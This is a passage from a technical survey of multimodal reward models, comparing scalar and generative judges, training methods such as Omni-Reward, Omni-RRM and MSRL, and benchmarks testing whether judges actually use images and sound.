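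The human comparison doesn't show whether the worse timing is audible, because people chose the best clip overall. They may not have noticed the timing, or they may have noticed it and accepted it in exchange for better pictures and sound. Asking people about synchronisation alone, as Guan and colleagues did, would distinguish these cases. If the timing is audibly worse, a developer could add a separate synchronisation reward to VA-Judger's scores, but would then have to choose its weight.

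## Training one model to judge text, images and sound

VA-Judger scores only short videos with sound. An assistant that also answers questions, edits pictures and describes recordings needs a judge for each of those tasks, and preference labels are scarce for many of them, especially those involving audio. Several teams have therefore trained one model to judge many tasks, hoping that what it learns from plentiful text and image comparisons will carry over to the rest.

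Most of these models use the design described at the start, in which encoders feed a language model that either produces a score through a scoring layer (a scalar model) or writes a verdict (a generative model).

### A score or a written verdict

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared these designs for judging text answers about images. They trained each version from the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 200,000 preference pairs. One version writes a critique and passes it to a scoring layer. Another writes only "1" or "2" to name the better answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including two categories from Multimodal RewardBench. Its last row is R1-Reward, a generative model from May 2025 that writes its reasoning about two answers before naming the better one.

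| Design | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety | Coding | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.5 | 42.9 | 49.3 | 75.6 |
| Critique, then score | 63.9 | 78.5 | 52.3 | 62.8 |
| Verdict only, untrained | 64.4 | 77.6 | 59.6 | 53.1 |
| Verdict only, trained | 69.3 | 75.3 | 55.5 | 73.1 |
| R1-Reward before reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 95.7 | 57.4 | 64.1 |
| R1-Reward | 82.2 | 99.6 | 79.6 | 71.4 |

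The scalar model trails the trained verdict-only model on Multimodal RewardBench almost entirely because of safety, where it does worse than guessing. Without that category, the scalar model averages 68.1% and the verdict-only model 68.3%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the training data lacked safety examples, and their later tests support this, since a scalar model trained on a different collection reached 97.7% on safety. The coding scores are harder to explain by training data, because no single collection brought a scalar model above 57.2%, while R1-Reward reached 79.6%. R1-Reward scored only 57.4% before reinforcement learning, so written reasoning alone did not produce its result.

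A second controlled comparison also found little difference between the designs. For MSRL, Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative models on the same multimodal pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench. At 4 billion parameters, the scalar model led 61.2% to 60.5%, and at 8 billion, the generative model led 66.6% to 64.3%. Training data and method seem to matter more than whether the model outputs a number or a verdict.

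The designs differ much more in how much computation they need. A scalar model can rank eight answers for GRPO by scoring each one once. Zhang and colleagues had R1-Reward compare all 56 ordered pairs and write out its reasoning for each. Using both orders suits the model, which they describe as highly sensitive to answer order. A generative model could score each answer separately, but this works poorly without special training. When the *Omni-Reward* team tried it with six general models, accuracy was 18 to 29 points lower than with direct comparison. Part of the loss may come from equal scores, which leave no winner.

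Developers can check a generative model's written assessment for mistakes, such as describing a blue car as red. However, a plausible assessment does not prove that the model reached its verdict that way. Developers can also sample several verdicts and take a vote. With 16 votes, the 8-billion-parameter MSRL model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 75.9% to 77.5%, but the model had to write 16 assessments instead of one.

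Zhang and colleagues also used R1-Reward and their own scalar model, BaseReward, to train a smaller vision-language model with GRPO. The model trained with BaseReward did better on seven of nine measures, mostly by about a point or less. On MathVista, a mathematics test, training with BaseReward lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 60.9%. The best results came from a hybrid reward, which is 1 when the answer matches a known solution and sigmoid(score) otherwise. It raised MathVista accuracy to 64.3%. However, a wrong answer with a very high score gets almost as much reward as a correct one.

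### What BaseReward's tests changed

BaseReward computes its score with a small two-layer network. A SiLU activation function between the layers lets the network compute more than a weighted sum. On VL-RewardBench, this design reached 76.5%, compared with 71.2% for the usual single layer. Networks with three, four and five layers reached 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs can shift results by a few points, so the advantage of two layers is less certain than the 5.3-point gap implies.

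Zhang and colleagues also tried the centring term that Lu and colleagues used for spoken dialogue, which keeps the two scores in a pair close to zero on average. Accuracy generally fell as they gave the term more weight, whereas it had risen slightly in the dialogue model. They tried dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length to discourage a preference for long answers, but this did not help either.

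The most useful tests of multimodal training compared data collections one at a time. Models trained on each of four text-only preference collections scored 68% to 71% on Multimodal RewardBench, at least as high as models trained on most of the multimodal collections. The hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench require a judge to notice that an answer describes something absent from the image. On these, models trained on the same text collections scored only 58% to 63%, while those trained on three multimodal collections scored 78% to 96%. Text pairs can evidently teach a model to recognise unsafe answers or bad arithmetic, but they contain no examples of checking a claim against a picture.

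The final BaseReward model was trained on 2.8 million text-only and multimodal preference pairs. It scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for R1-Reward. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 72.8%, well below R1-Reward's 82.2%, and its coding accuracy was only 50.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low coding accuracy to the lack of coding preferences in their data.

### Omni-Reward: nine tasks and written criteria

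BaseReward does not take audio. The benchmark built for *Omni-Reward* does, and it also covers tasks that most reward models ignore. (It is called Omni-RewardBench, a name it shares with a different benchmark by Chan and colleagues.) Its nine tasks are:

- answering a text request
- answering questions about an image, a video or a recording (three tasks)
- generating an image, a video, a sound or a 3D object from text (four tasks)
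- editing an image

Each of the 3,725 pairs comes with a written criterion, and the same two outputs can appear several times with different criteria. For example, one request is to replace a cup of coffee in a photograph with beer. The criterion is whether the foam and colour make the drink easy to recognise as beer, so an edit can win even if another looks better overall. Three doctoral students on the research team judged whether the first output was better, the second was better, or the two were equal. The team discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. Agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701.

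The criteria make the test harder for models with strong preferences of their own. The researchers first asked each model to choose without a criterion, then split the pairs by whether its choice matched the label. When they added the criterion, GPT-4o-mini was 26 points less accurate on the pairs where its first choice had not matched the label than on those where it had, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 19 points less accurate. Both models seem to have followed their own preferences even when the criterion required a different choice.

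The training data has 317,000 preference pairs. About 248,000 come from existing collections and record general preferences. For the other 69,000, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favours one of two existing outputs, and three other models checked that the label followed from that criterion. The data covers text answers, answers about images, generated images and generated videos. It does not cover recordings, generated sounds, 3D objects or image editing.

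The main model is a scalar reward model based on MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts text, images and audio. The researchers froze its vision and audio encoders and trained only the language model and the scoring layer, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The model receives the criterion as an instruction, so it can give the same image different scores under different criteria. The researchers also trained a generative version on 10,000 pairs, but it does not accept audio.

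With ties excluded, the scalar model averaged 73.68% over all nine tasks. On the seven tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports, the scalar model averaged 74.5%, about two points below the 76.66% scored by Claude, a much larger model. The comparison models date from 2025 or earlier.

### How much of the audio gain is better hearing?

With ties counted, 35 existing models averaged 67.32% on text answers. Only six of them could be used to judge which of two generated sounds better met a criterion, and they averaged 34.75%, about what random choice among "first", "second" and "tie" would give. With ties excluded, they averaged 52.57%, also close to chance.

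*Omni-Reward* then trains MiniCPM-o-2.6 on different parts of its data. Training on text pairs alone raises the model's accuracy on generated audio from 21.90% to 55.96%. The next table shows accuracy with ties excluded, except in the last column.

| Training data | Text | Answers about audio | Generated images | Generated audio | Generated audio, ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.04 | 69.76 | 58.50 | 54.80 | 21.90 |
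| Text answers | 85.25 | 74.55 | 51.47 | 58.08 | 55.96 |
| Answers about images | 85.79 | 74.25 | 47.62 | 63.64 | 61.31 |
| Generated images and videos | 59.84 | 63.47 | 67.80 | 58.84 | 56.93 |
| Everything without written criteria | 62.30 | 59.28 | 68.03 | 66.16 | 64.00 |
| Everything | 85.79 | 75.45 | 67.12 | 66.41 | 63.99 |

Text training raises the model's accuracy on audio pairs by 34 points when ties are included, but by only 3 when they are excluded. Based on the percentages, 396 of the 411 pairs have a clear winner and 15 are ties. Before training, the model got 217 of the 396 right when it had to choose a winner, but only 90 of all 411 when it could also answer "tie", so it must have called many pairs ties. After text training, it got 230 right either way. With ties included, that is 140 more correct answers than before, of which 127 come from no longer answering "tie" and 13 from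 choosing the better sound more often. A difference of 13 in 396 is small enough to be chance.

The scoring rule caused much of this change. The untrained model had to write one of three verdicts, while the trained one gave each sound a score. For scalar models, the researchers counted a pair as a tie when its two scores differed by less than a threshold, and they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test itself. Because the test has so few ties, the best threshold almost never produces one. A coin toss between the two sounds would score 48% under this rule, more than twice the untrained model's 21.90%.

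Some of the improvement from the full data is real, however. The fully trained model got 263 of the 396 pairs right, 46 more than the untrained model, a difference well beyond chance. The audio encoder was frozen and supplied the same vectors before and after training, so the language model must have learned to use those vectors better or to apply a request or criterion more carefully. Answers about images contributed more to this improvement than text did, and adding the pairs with written criteria made almost no difference for generated audio (263 right with them, 262 without). The model was still wrong on one audio pair in three, and all the sounds came from one generator, Tango.

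However, text training lowered accuracy on generated images from 58.50% to 51.47%, and on generated videos from 61.16% to 49.79%. Training on generated images and videos raised accuracy on 3D objects, which the test shows as sets of rendered pictures, from 54.92% to 77.27%, although the training data contained no 3D preferences.

### Omni-RRM: judgments written by stronger models

Audio preferences are scarce mainly because people have to make them. *Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaced those people with two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro. First, a stronger and a weaker model answered the same question about an image, video or recording. The judges then scored both answers from 0 to 10, named the better one, and wrote a justification under each of five headings: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety.

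Kong and colleagues kept a pair only if both judges chose the same winner, then removed duplicates, malformed outputs and pairs of equally poor answers. These steps removed 10% to 29% of the pairs from each source and left 41,000, of which 11,800 concern audio. The judges were needed because the stronger model did not always give the better answer. They preferred the weaker model's answer in as many as 32% of the audio pairs from one source.

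Omni-RRM, a generative model based on Qwen2.5-Omni, first learns to imitate these judgments. It then goes through GRPO with the reward

reward = 0.5 × preference + 0.3 × rubric + 0.2 × format

preference = 0.6 × direction + 0.4 × (1 − error / 10)

where direction is 1 for the right winner and −1 for the wrong one, and error is the total distance between the model's two scores and the judges' average scores. Suppose the judges gave the answers 8 and 5. If the model gives 7 and 6, the error is 2 and the preference part is 0.92. If it gives 6 and 7, the error is 4 and the winner is wrong. Kong and colleagues' formula would then give −0.36.

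The rubric part checks that all five justifications are present and that comparison words such as "better" or "than" support the verdict. It does not check whether a justification is true. A model could cite a sound that isn't in the recording and still get full marks for the rubric.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter models. The version without justifications had the same two training stages.

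| Model | VL-RewardBench, reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench, preference | ShareGPT-Video | Audio-HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 57.8 | 57.5 | 66.3 | 62.4 |
| Omni-RRM, imitation only | 60.4 | 61.0 | 70.5 | 62.8 |
| Without justifications | 64.0 | 60.6 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| Omni-RRM | 67.1 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 66.8 |

The average rose from 61.0% to 71.8%, a gain of 10.8 points. The "17.7% absolute gain" in the abstract is actually the relative increase. Most of the gain came from GRPO rather than imitation. Writing justifications raised scores by 11 to 12 points on two of the tests but by only 2.5 points on audio.

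The audio result is also weak evidence of listening skill. Kong and colleagues made the test by converting text prompts into synthetic speech and keeping the original text answers and labels, because they found no suitable benchmark with real recordings. A model that transcribes the prompt correctly has nearly all the information it needs. They acknowledge that the test has no recording noise or natural variation between speakers. Omni-RRM's training pairs likewise contain only text answers, so training never involves choosing the better of two voices or pictures.

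Training on several modalities slightly improved accuracy in judging audio. The 3-billion-parameter version reached 63.8% accuracy on the audio test after training on audio alone and 65.1% after training on images, video and audio. Accuracy was 64.0% without images and 63.5% without video, so nearly all of the benefit disappeared when either was missing.

Four annotators checked 300 of the training pairs. Their majority choice matched the label 83% of the time, and they accepted 79% of the justifications. So about one in six labels that two models agree on is wrong by human standards, and Omni-RRM learns those errors.

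Omni-RRM chose among five answers from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and beat a majority vote by 0.6 points on image questions, 0.9 on video and 1.7 on video with sound. Each comparison took about 3.7 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Choosing one of five answers requires at least four comparisons, or about 15 seconds per question.

### MSRL: learning to judge from text first

Omni-RRM creates new multimodal labels, whereas MSRL uses the text labels that already exist. Wang and colleagues train a generative model in three stages:

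1. The model imitates 40,000 text judgments with written reasons. It then judges 400,000 text pairs with GRPO, earning a reward for the right verdict and for following the format. The vision encoder stays frozen.
2. GPT-5 replaces the images and videos in about 20,000 multimodal pairs with captions, and the model judges the captions. It earns an extra 0.2 for naming the task correctly, such as image generation. The researchers mix in some of the earlier text pairs so that it does not forget them.
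3. The model judges about 20,000 pairs with the actual images and videos.

Between the caption training and the last stage, a distillation step connects words to pictures. The caption-trained model judges each pair several times, and the researchers use the majority verdict in place of a human label and keep the most confident explanation that supports it. They then train the model to write the caption and that explanation from the picture itself.

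The full method scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench. The score fell to 68.8% without the first stage, which trains on text, 74.3% without the caption pairs, 73.4% without distillation and 72.6% without the last stage. The text stage contributes most, but removing it also removes the 40,000 written judgments, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on text.

MSRL also improved the judging of generated videos, from 68.3% to 81.4% on GenAI-Bench but only from 78.2% to 80.1% on VideoGen-RewardBench. In *Omni-Reward*, by contrast, text training made the model worse at judging generated videos. That model had no further training after text, while MSRL follows the text stage with captions and real videos, which may explain the difference. Text preferences appear to be a good start for training a multimodal judge, but not enough without multimodal examples.

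The caption stage can miss quality defects because captions usually describe what is in a picture and seldom mention slight blur, flicker or a malformed finger. If two videos have the same caption, the model has no basis for choosing between them, just as a transcript gives it no basis for choosing between two readings of "Canberra". Only the distillation step and the last stage expose the model to such defects. Wang and colleagues did not test audio, and a version for speech would need captions that describe the voice as well as the words.

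### Comparisons made by editing captions

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, used no preference labels for training. They took captions from the web, damaged them, and treated the originals as preferred. For example, a damaged caption might call a red fence blue. Other edits shuffled the clauses or replaced the end of the caption with the end of another, and 15% of the rejected captions belonged to a different image. Building 22,000 pairs of preferred and rejected captions took 10 seconds on one processor core.

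The edits are small because the alternatives Li and colleagues tried worked poorly. When they paired human captions with captions written by a model, the two differed in style and length as well as accuracy, and a reward model trained on those pairs scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. When they used only captions from other images, the model reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than an untrained model on the benchmark. It only had to recognise that a caption was about the wrong subject, which was too easy to teach it to check details.

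The reward model is very small. Li and colleagues freeze a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, and average its internal vectors over the tokens of the response. The score is

r = w · (average vector)

where w is a list of learned weights, 2,048 of them for the 2-billion-parameter model. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss with eight pairs at a time and compares every original caption in the batch with every damaged one, which gives 64 comparisons.

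The vectors come from a middle layer rather than the last. This choice added 5.8 points in the 4-billion-parameter model, and in the two largest models the best layer was 12 layers below the top. The final layers prepare the next word, and may lose some of the information needed for judging in the process. The researchers chose the layer using the human labels in Multimodal RewardBench, so the method still needs some labels.

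With the frozen 32-billion-parameter model, the small scoring layer beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench and roughly matched it on two other benchmarks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is a modest standard. The same frozen model, asked directly for a verdict, is a better comparison. On MMRB2, the only benchmark on which Li and colleagues tried this, the direct verdicts were right 64.6% of the time and the scoring layer 59.9%. The scoring layer takes less computation to run, since it needs one pass per response and generates no text. Training it took about a thousandth of the computation of fine-tuning the whole model.

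When the model was frozen and only its scoring layer was trained, 15,000 pairs built from edited captions also gave 3 to 5 points more accuracy than 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, an established human-oriented collection for reducing hallucinations. Training the whole model raised the RLAIF-V result by 11 points, so the advantage of edited captions applies mainly when the model stays frozen.

Li and colleagues also derive what such a reward measures. For an unrestricted score and comparisons between unrelated captions, the ideal reward is

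r(y) = (1/β) × log(p(y) / q(y)) + constant

where p(y) is the probability of the text y as an original caption for the image, q(y) is its probability as a damaged one, and β is a fixed scale of 0.1. The real scoring layer only approximates this, but the formula explains an important limit. The reward is high for text that does not look like a damaged caption, and it contains no term for how serious an error is. If a generator makes mistakes unlike the edits, such as adding a plausible object that is not in the picture, the reward may miss them.

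The choice of edits therefore matters more than the benchmark score suggests. Li and colleagues split the edits into those CLIP could detect and those it could not, and trained a scoring layer on each half. The two layers reached similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

To make the comparisons more relevant, the researchers then sampled captions from the generator itself, labelled the errors with automatic checks, and retrained the scoring layer on the resulting pairs. This reduced a standard measure of invented objects in captions by 5.1 points. A similar procedure for generated images raised the share that passed automatic checks by 5.4 points. However, the retrained scoring layers did worse on every reward benchmark, so a developer choosing by benchmark accuracy would have kept the original, less useful version.

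## Testing whether a reward model sees and hears

A reward benchmark can give a high score to a judge that hardly uses the picture or the sound. When a judge compares two text answers about an image, it can often recognise the better one from the text alone, for instance because that answer is longer or contains no odd details. Researchers test for this by removing or changing the picture or sound and checking whether the verdicts change.

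### Shortcuts in the text

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model can learn from wording alone. They trained scalar models from the vision-language model InternVL2-8B on three collections of preference pairs about images. They removed the images from the training data, the test data or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test pairs from the same collection as the training pairs.

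| Images in training | Images in test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 91.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 90.1 |

Models that never received an image scored within 1.2 points of models that always received one. Models trained with images lost only 2.8 points when the images were removed, so even those models could reach most of their correct verdicts from the text.

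POVID shows how such a shortcut arises. Its developers made the rejected answers by adding false details to correct ones, and these details are often irrelevant to the question. A model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant details without checking them against the picture. Length is another clue, since the preferred answer is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs. When the researchers balanced the lengths in the test sets, text-only accuracy fell only slightly, so the models had evidently learned to use subtler clues as well.

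These clues often fail on other data. Models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own collection but 68.1% on the other two, and in one case the model trained on POVID fell from 100% to 47.8%. To find out whether text shortcuts were responsible, Li, Wen and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model trained on the same data got the pair right. The model trained with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on the rest. Some of that gap would appear even without shortcuts, because pairs with wrong labels or very subtle differences are hard for both models.

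Their remedy is to train a text-only model alongside the multimodal one and give more weight to the pairs the text-only model gets wrong. This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

### Removing or editing the picture

VL-RewardBench, which was used to test many of the models in the previous section, has three kinds of task: general requests about images, hallucination detection, and visual reasoning. Published scores are not always comparable because accuracy can be calculated in two ways. Zhang and colleagues explain in their work on BaseReward that overall accuracy counts every pair equally, while macro accuracy averages the results for the task categories. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025), a scalar model from January 2025, scored 65.8% on overall accuracy and 70.0% on macro accuracy, so it must have done worse in the larger categories.

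*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) cites earlier work which found that giving judges the image raises their accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%. That work also found that judges favour the more informative of two answers even when it contradicts the image. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge uses the image.

Blanking out the image is a crude test. Khanbayov and Kurban found that four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it was an unrelated picture, which suggests that they were partly responding to whether there was a picture at all. Four general open-weight judges showed the opposite pattern, changing 24% of their verdicts with a blank image and 41% with an unrelated one.

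Their main test edits the picture so that a false statement becomes true. Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 40 and a written solution reads it as 60. The judge should reject the solution. The researchers then redraw the bar at 60, keep the text the same, and check whether the judge changes its verdict. As a control, they re-encode the image without changing its content. The result is

grounding score = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by the re-encoding

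The grounding score is 0 for a judge that ignores the image and 1 for a judge that always follows it. Across nine judges and four sets of questions, the edit changed an average of 41.0% of verdicts and the re-encoding changed 3.8%, which gives a grounding score of 0.37.

A low score can mean that the judge either ignored the picture or used it and missed the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore added a test with the original picture, in which the judge has to score a correct solution above one with a visual error. A judge without the picture would succeed at most half the time, and less often if it gives ties. The table shows six of the nine judges.

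| Judge | Grounding score | Detects the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

The clearest example of a misleading result is Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The model detected the error in all 22 items, so it was using the pictures, but its grounding score was zero. The scoring may be part of the reason. A verdict counts as changed only if the judge's rating crosses a threshold, which hid smaller changes on ScienceQA. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend reporting both tests together, and the second needs no edited images.

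Gemini 3.5 Flash is the only current frontier model in the group and scores best on both tests. Better perception seems to help, although two of the four question sets are small, with only 16 and 22 questions.

A judge needs to use relevant images, but it can also be too sensitive to irrelevant ones. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested judges on decisions about text, accompanied by an image they were told to disregard. The images made the verdicts less stable without adding useful information.

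### Replacing the sound with a caption

*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with the benchmark in *Omni-Reward*, is a benchmark for judges that must use text, sound and vision together. Each of its 1,375 items has a question, a recording, an image or video, and two text answers. In one item, the question is what is happening, and the options include pulling a door and pulling a window. The recording is of something sliding on a rail, and the picture shows an open window and no door, so a judge needs both to be sure.

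Eight models answered each question, and a panel of eight models, given the known solution, scored the answers. Chan and colleagues converted each panel member's scores to a ranking and added up the rankings, because different models use the scale differently. They dropped answers whose scores varied too much, then paired the best remaining answer with the worst. Graduate researchers checked every pair.

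Few models accept all three modalities, so Chan and colleagues also tested vision-language models that received a written caption instead of the sound. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over both orders of the answers. GPT-4o and InternVL3-78B received captions, and the other two models received the recordings.

| Judge | Picture and sound | Picture only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
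| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.81 | 80.69 | 78.59 |
| GPT-4o, with captions | 81.85 | 79.32 | – |
| InternVL3-78B, with captions | 78.83 | 76.35 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.03 | 71.56 | 66.33 |

The two-point gap between Gemini, which heard the recording, and GPT-4o, which was given a caption, is small enough to be chance. Gemini still scored 80.69% without the recording, and GPT-4o scored 79.32% without the caption, so the recording added 3.1 points and the caption 2.5. Most of the judges' accuracy above chance therefore doesn't depend on the sound, and the benchmark can't show much about how well they hear or whether a caption is nearly as good as hearing.

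Gemini also scored 78.59% without the picture. The picture and the sound may each contain enough information to answer many of the questions, or the answers may be easy to tell apart by their wording. Many of the answers describe what the model that wrote them saw or heard. Testing the judges with neither picture nor sound would distinguish these explanations, but Chan and colleagues report no such test.

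The way the benchmark was built probably favours captions too. Six of the eight models that wrote the answers received captions in place of a missing modality, as did six of the eight models on the panel. If a caption left out an important sound, the panel was more likely to disagree and the item was more likely to be removed.

Captions help weaker judges more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.01% with the picture alone, 67.38% with captions from Qwen2-Audio, and 71.67% with captions from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the Gemini captions, GPT-4o reached 83.09%, less than one percentage point behind Gemini 2.5 Flash.

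Omni-RewardBench cannot measure how much captions lose about sound quality or timing, because all its answers are text and most of its questions are about what is happening. To test a judge of sound quality or synchronisation, a developer needs generated recordings or clips, such as the rated clips that Guan and colleagues used for SyncReward.

Training with captions can also teach a model to rely on the text instead of the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained a model on visual questions with a caption of each image in the prompt, so it could often find the answer in the text. It earned as much reward as a model trained on the images alone. But with only the image available at test time, its score on the main test rose by 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the other model.

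### Rating one answer at a time, and choosing the best

The near-tie also depends on whether the judges compare answers or rate them separately. Chan and colleagues had each model rate single answers from 1 to 5 and counted a pair as correct only if the preferred answer got the higher rating, so ties, which are probably common with only five ratings, counted as errors. Gemini's accuracy fell to 71.92% and GPT-4o's to 75.34%, which put GPT-4o with captions ahead of Gemini with the recordings. Kimi-Audio's accuracy rose from 55.49% when comparing answers to 70.83% when rating them. A developer who plans to use a judge's ratings as rewards therefore can't rely on its accuracy at comparing pairs.

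Chan and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a judge is for best-of-N selection. MiniCPM-o-2.6 generated up to 16 answers to each question, and judges from different parts of the ranking picked the best. Benchmark accuracy correlated with the accuracy of the chosen answers at 0.94 on OmniBench, which supplied about a fifth of the benchmark's questions, and at 0.72 on Daily-Omni, which supplied none. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation between judges in the accuracy of their chosen answers, so the benchmark is useful for discarding poor judges but less useful for choosing between two good ones.

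### Reversing the order of the answers

Earlier tests of GPT-4o-Audio found that it often chose whichever clip came second. Chan and colleagues measured order effects by presenting each pair both ways:

order effect = 100 × |accuracy in first order − accuracy in reversed order| / average accuracy

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.18% in one order and 81.45% in the other. Its order effect of 5.64 was the largest among the models that took all three modalities. The effect was 1.58 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 1.69 for GPT-4o with the original captions. Gemini's effect fell to 1.08 without the sound and 0.39 without the picture, so the extra information made it more accurate but more sensitive to order.

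This measure can miss a severe bias. If the better answer comes first in half the items, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% in both orders, and its order effect is zero. Counting how often the judge picks a different answer when the two are swapped would reveal this bias.

The order in which images are shown seems to matter more when the images are similar. *PosterReward* (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the best of several similar posters. The model tended to select the first poster if it was good enough, and its written reasoning then consisted mostly of reasons why the first was best. This reasoning would look convincing to anyone who saw the posters in only one order.

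*MJ1* (2026) reduced position bias during training. Its judge had been choosing the first answer about twice as often as the second, although each was correct equally often. After the researchers added a reward for consistent verdicts when the inputs swap places, the judge chose the two almost equally often. Consistency alone does not make a judge accurate, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is also consistent.

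### Failures of perception, dominance and fusion

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which a judge can go wrong with several modalities, and give an example of each.

The first is a perception failure, in which the judge misidentifies what it sees or hears. The question is which of four pictured instruments matches a recording of a drum beat. One answer chooses the French horn and the other the drums. The judge, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, prefers the French horn answer, and its stated reason is that the other answer mistakes the sound for a drum beat.

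In modality dominance, the judge gives too much weight to one modality and neglects another. In one example, a video shows a woman standing on a rock in the water, and splashing is audible throughout. The question is whether the water can be heard. One answer is no, because no splashes are visible, and the other is yes. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chooses the first and criticises the second for not mentioning what the video shows, although the question is only about the sound.

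A fusion failure occurs when the judge identifies each part correctly but combines them badly. In one example, the video shows a man and a puppy playing in the sea, and the audio has waves and a woman speaking. Gemini 2.5 Flash identifies all of this but answers that the sound and picture do not match, because no woman is visible. The labelled answer is that they match, since she could be the person filming.

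These categories are useful for deciding what to fix, but the paper gives no count of how often each failure occurs. It also infers the causes from the judges' written explanations, which are not always reliable. In the first two examples, the judge chose the more detailed answer, so a preference for detail could explain both. Muting the recording would help separate the causes. If the verdict on the splashing water stayed the same, the judge was probably not using the sound.

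One modality can dominate the reward even when a developer gives both equal weight. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) used a judge that gave separate scores for how well a response described the picture and the sound. The two scores had equal weight in the reward, but the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often. Training with this reward made the model's answers depend more on the image but no more on the sound.

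### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Benchmarks for images and text are larger and have better labels than those for sound. The first *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 items in which a judge compares text answers. The best judges at the time scored 72%. Li, Fan and colleagues later found that their own models' results on its safety and bias questions mostly reflected answer length, so large differences between judges on those questions may have little to do with safety.

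Its successor covers pictures that models generate as well as text. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

- generating an image from text
- editing one or more images
- producing a sequence of text and images, such as an illustrated guide
- reasoning about images, sometimes with sketches as part of the answer

For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues had nine AI judges compare each pair in both orders, then discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators compared the remaining pairs. The researchers removed about half of these because the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. The annotators agreed with each other 95.6% of the time on the pairs that were left. For the reasoning task, three annotators checked each answer separately, and a preferred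 answer had to be correct with no major errors in its reasoning.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the judges. Each judged every pair in both orders, and both verdicts count, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%.

| Judge | Image generation | Editing | Text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
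| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro is roughly 20 points below the annotators' agreement on the three generation tasks. The benchmark exaggerates this gap because it keeps pairs on which the AI judges disagreed and drops pairs on which people disagreed. This filtering may also slightly favour Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the nine judges used for it. It can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead in reasoning, where pairs weren't filtered this way.

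Smaller specialised scorers did much worse on generated images. CLIPScore reached 51.0%, ImageReward 54.0%, HPSv2 54.7%, PickScore 58.6% and HPSv3 60.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that several of these models were trained on images from older generators, which made different mistakes. This explanation fits VideoScore's decline on newer videos.

### What the judges prefer for the wrong reasons

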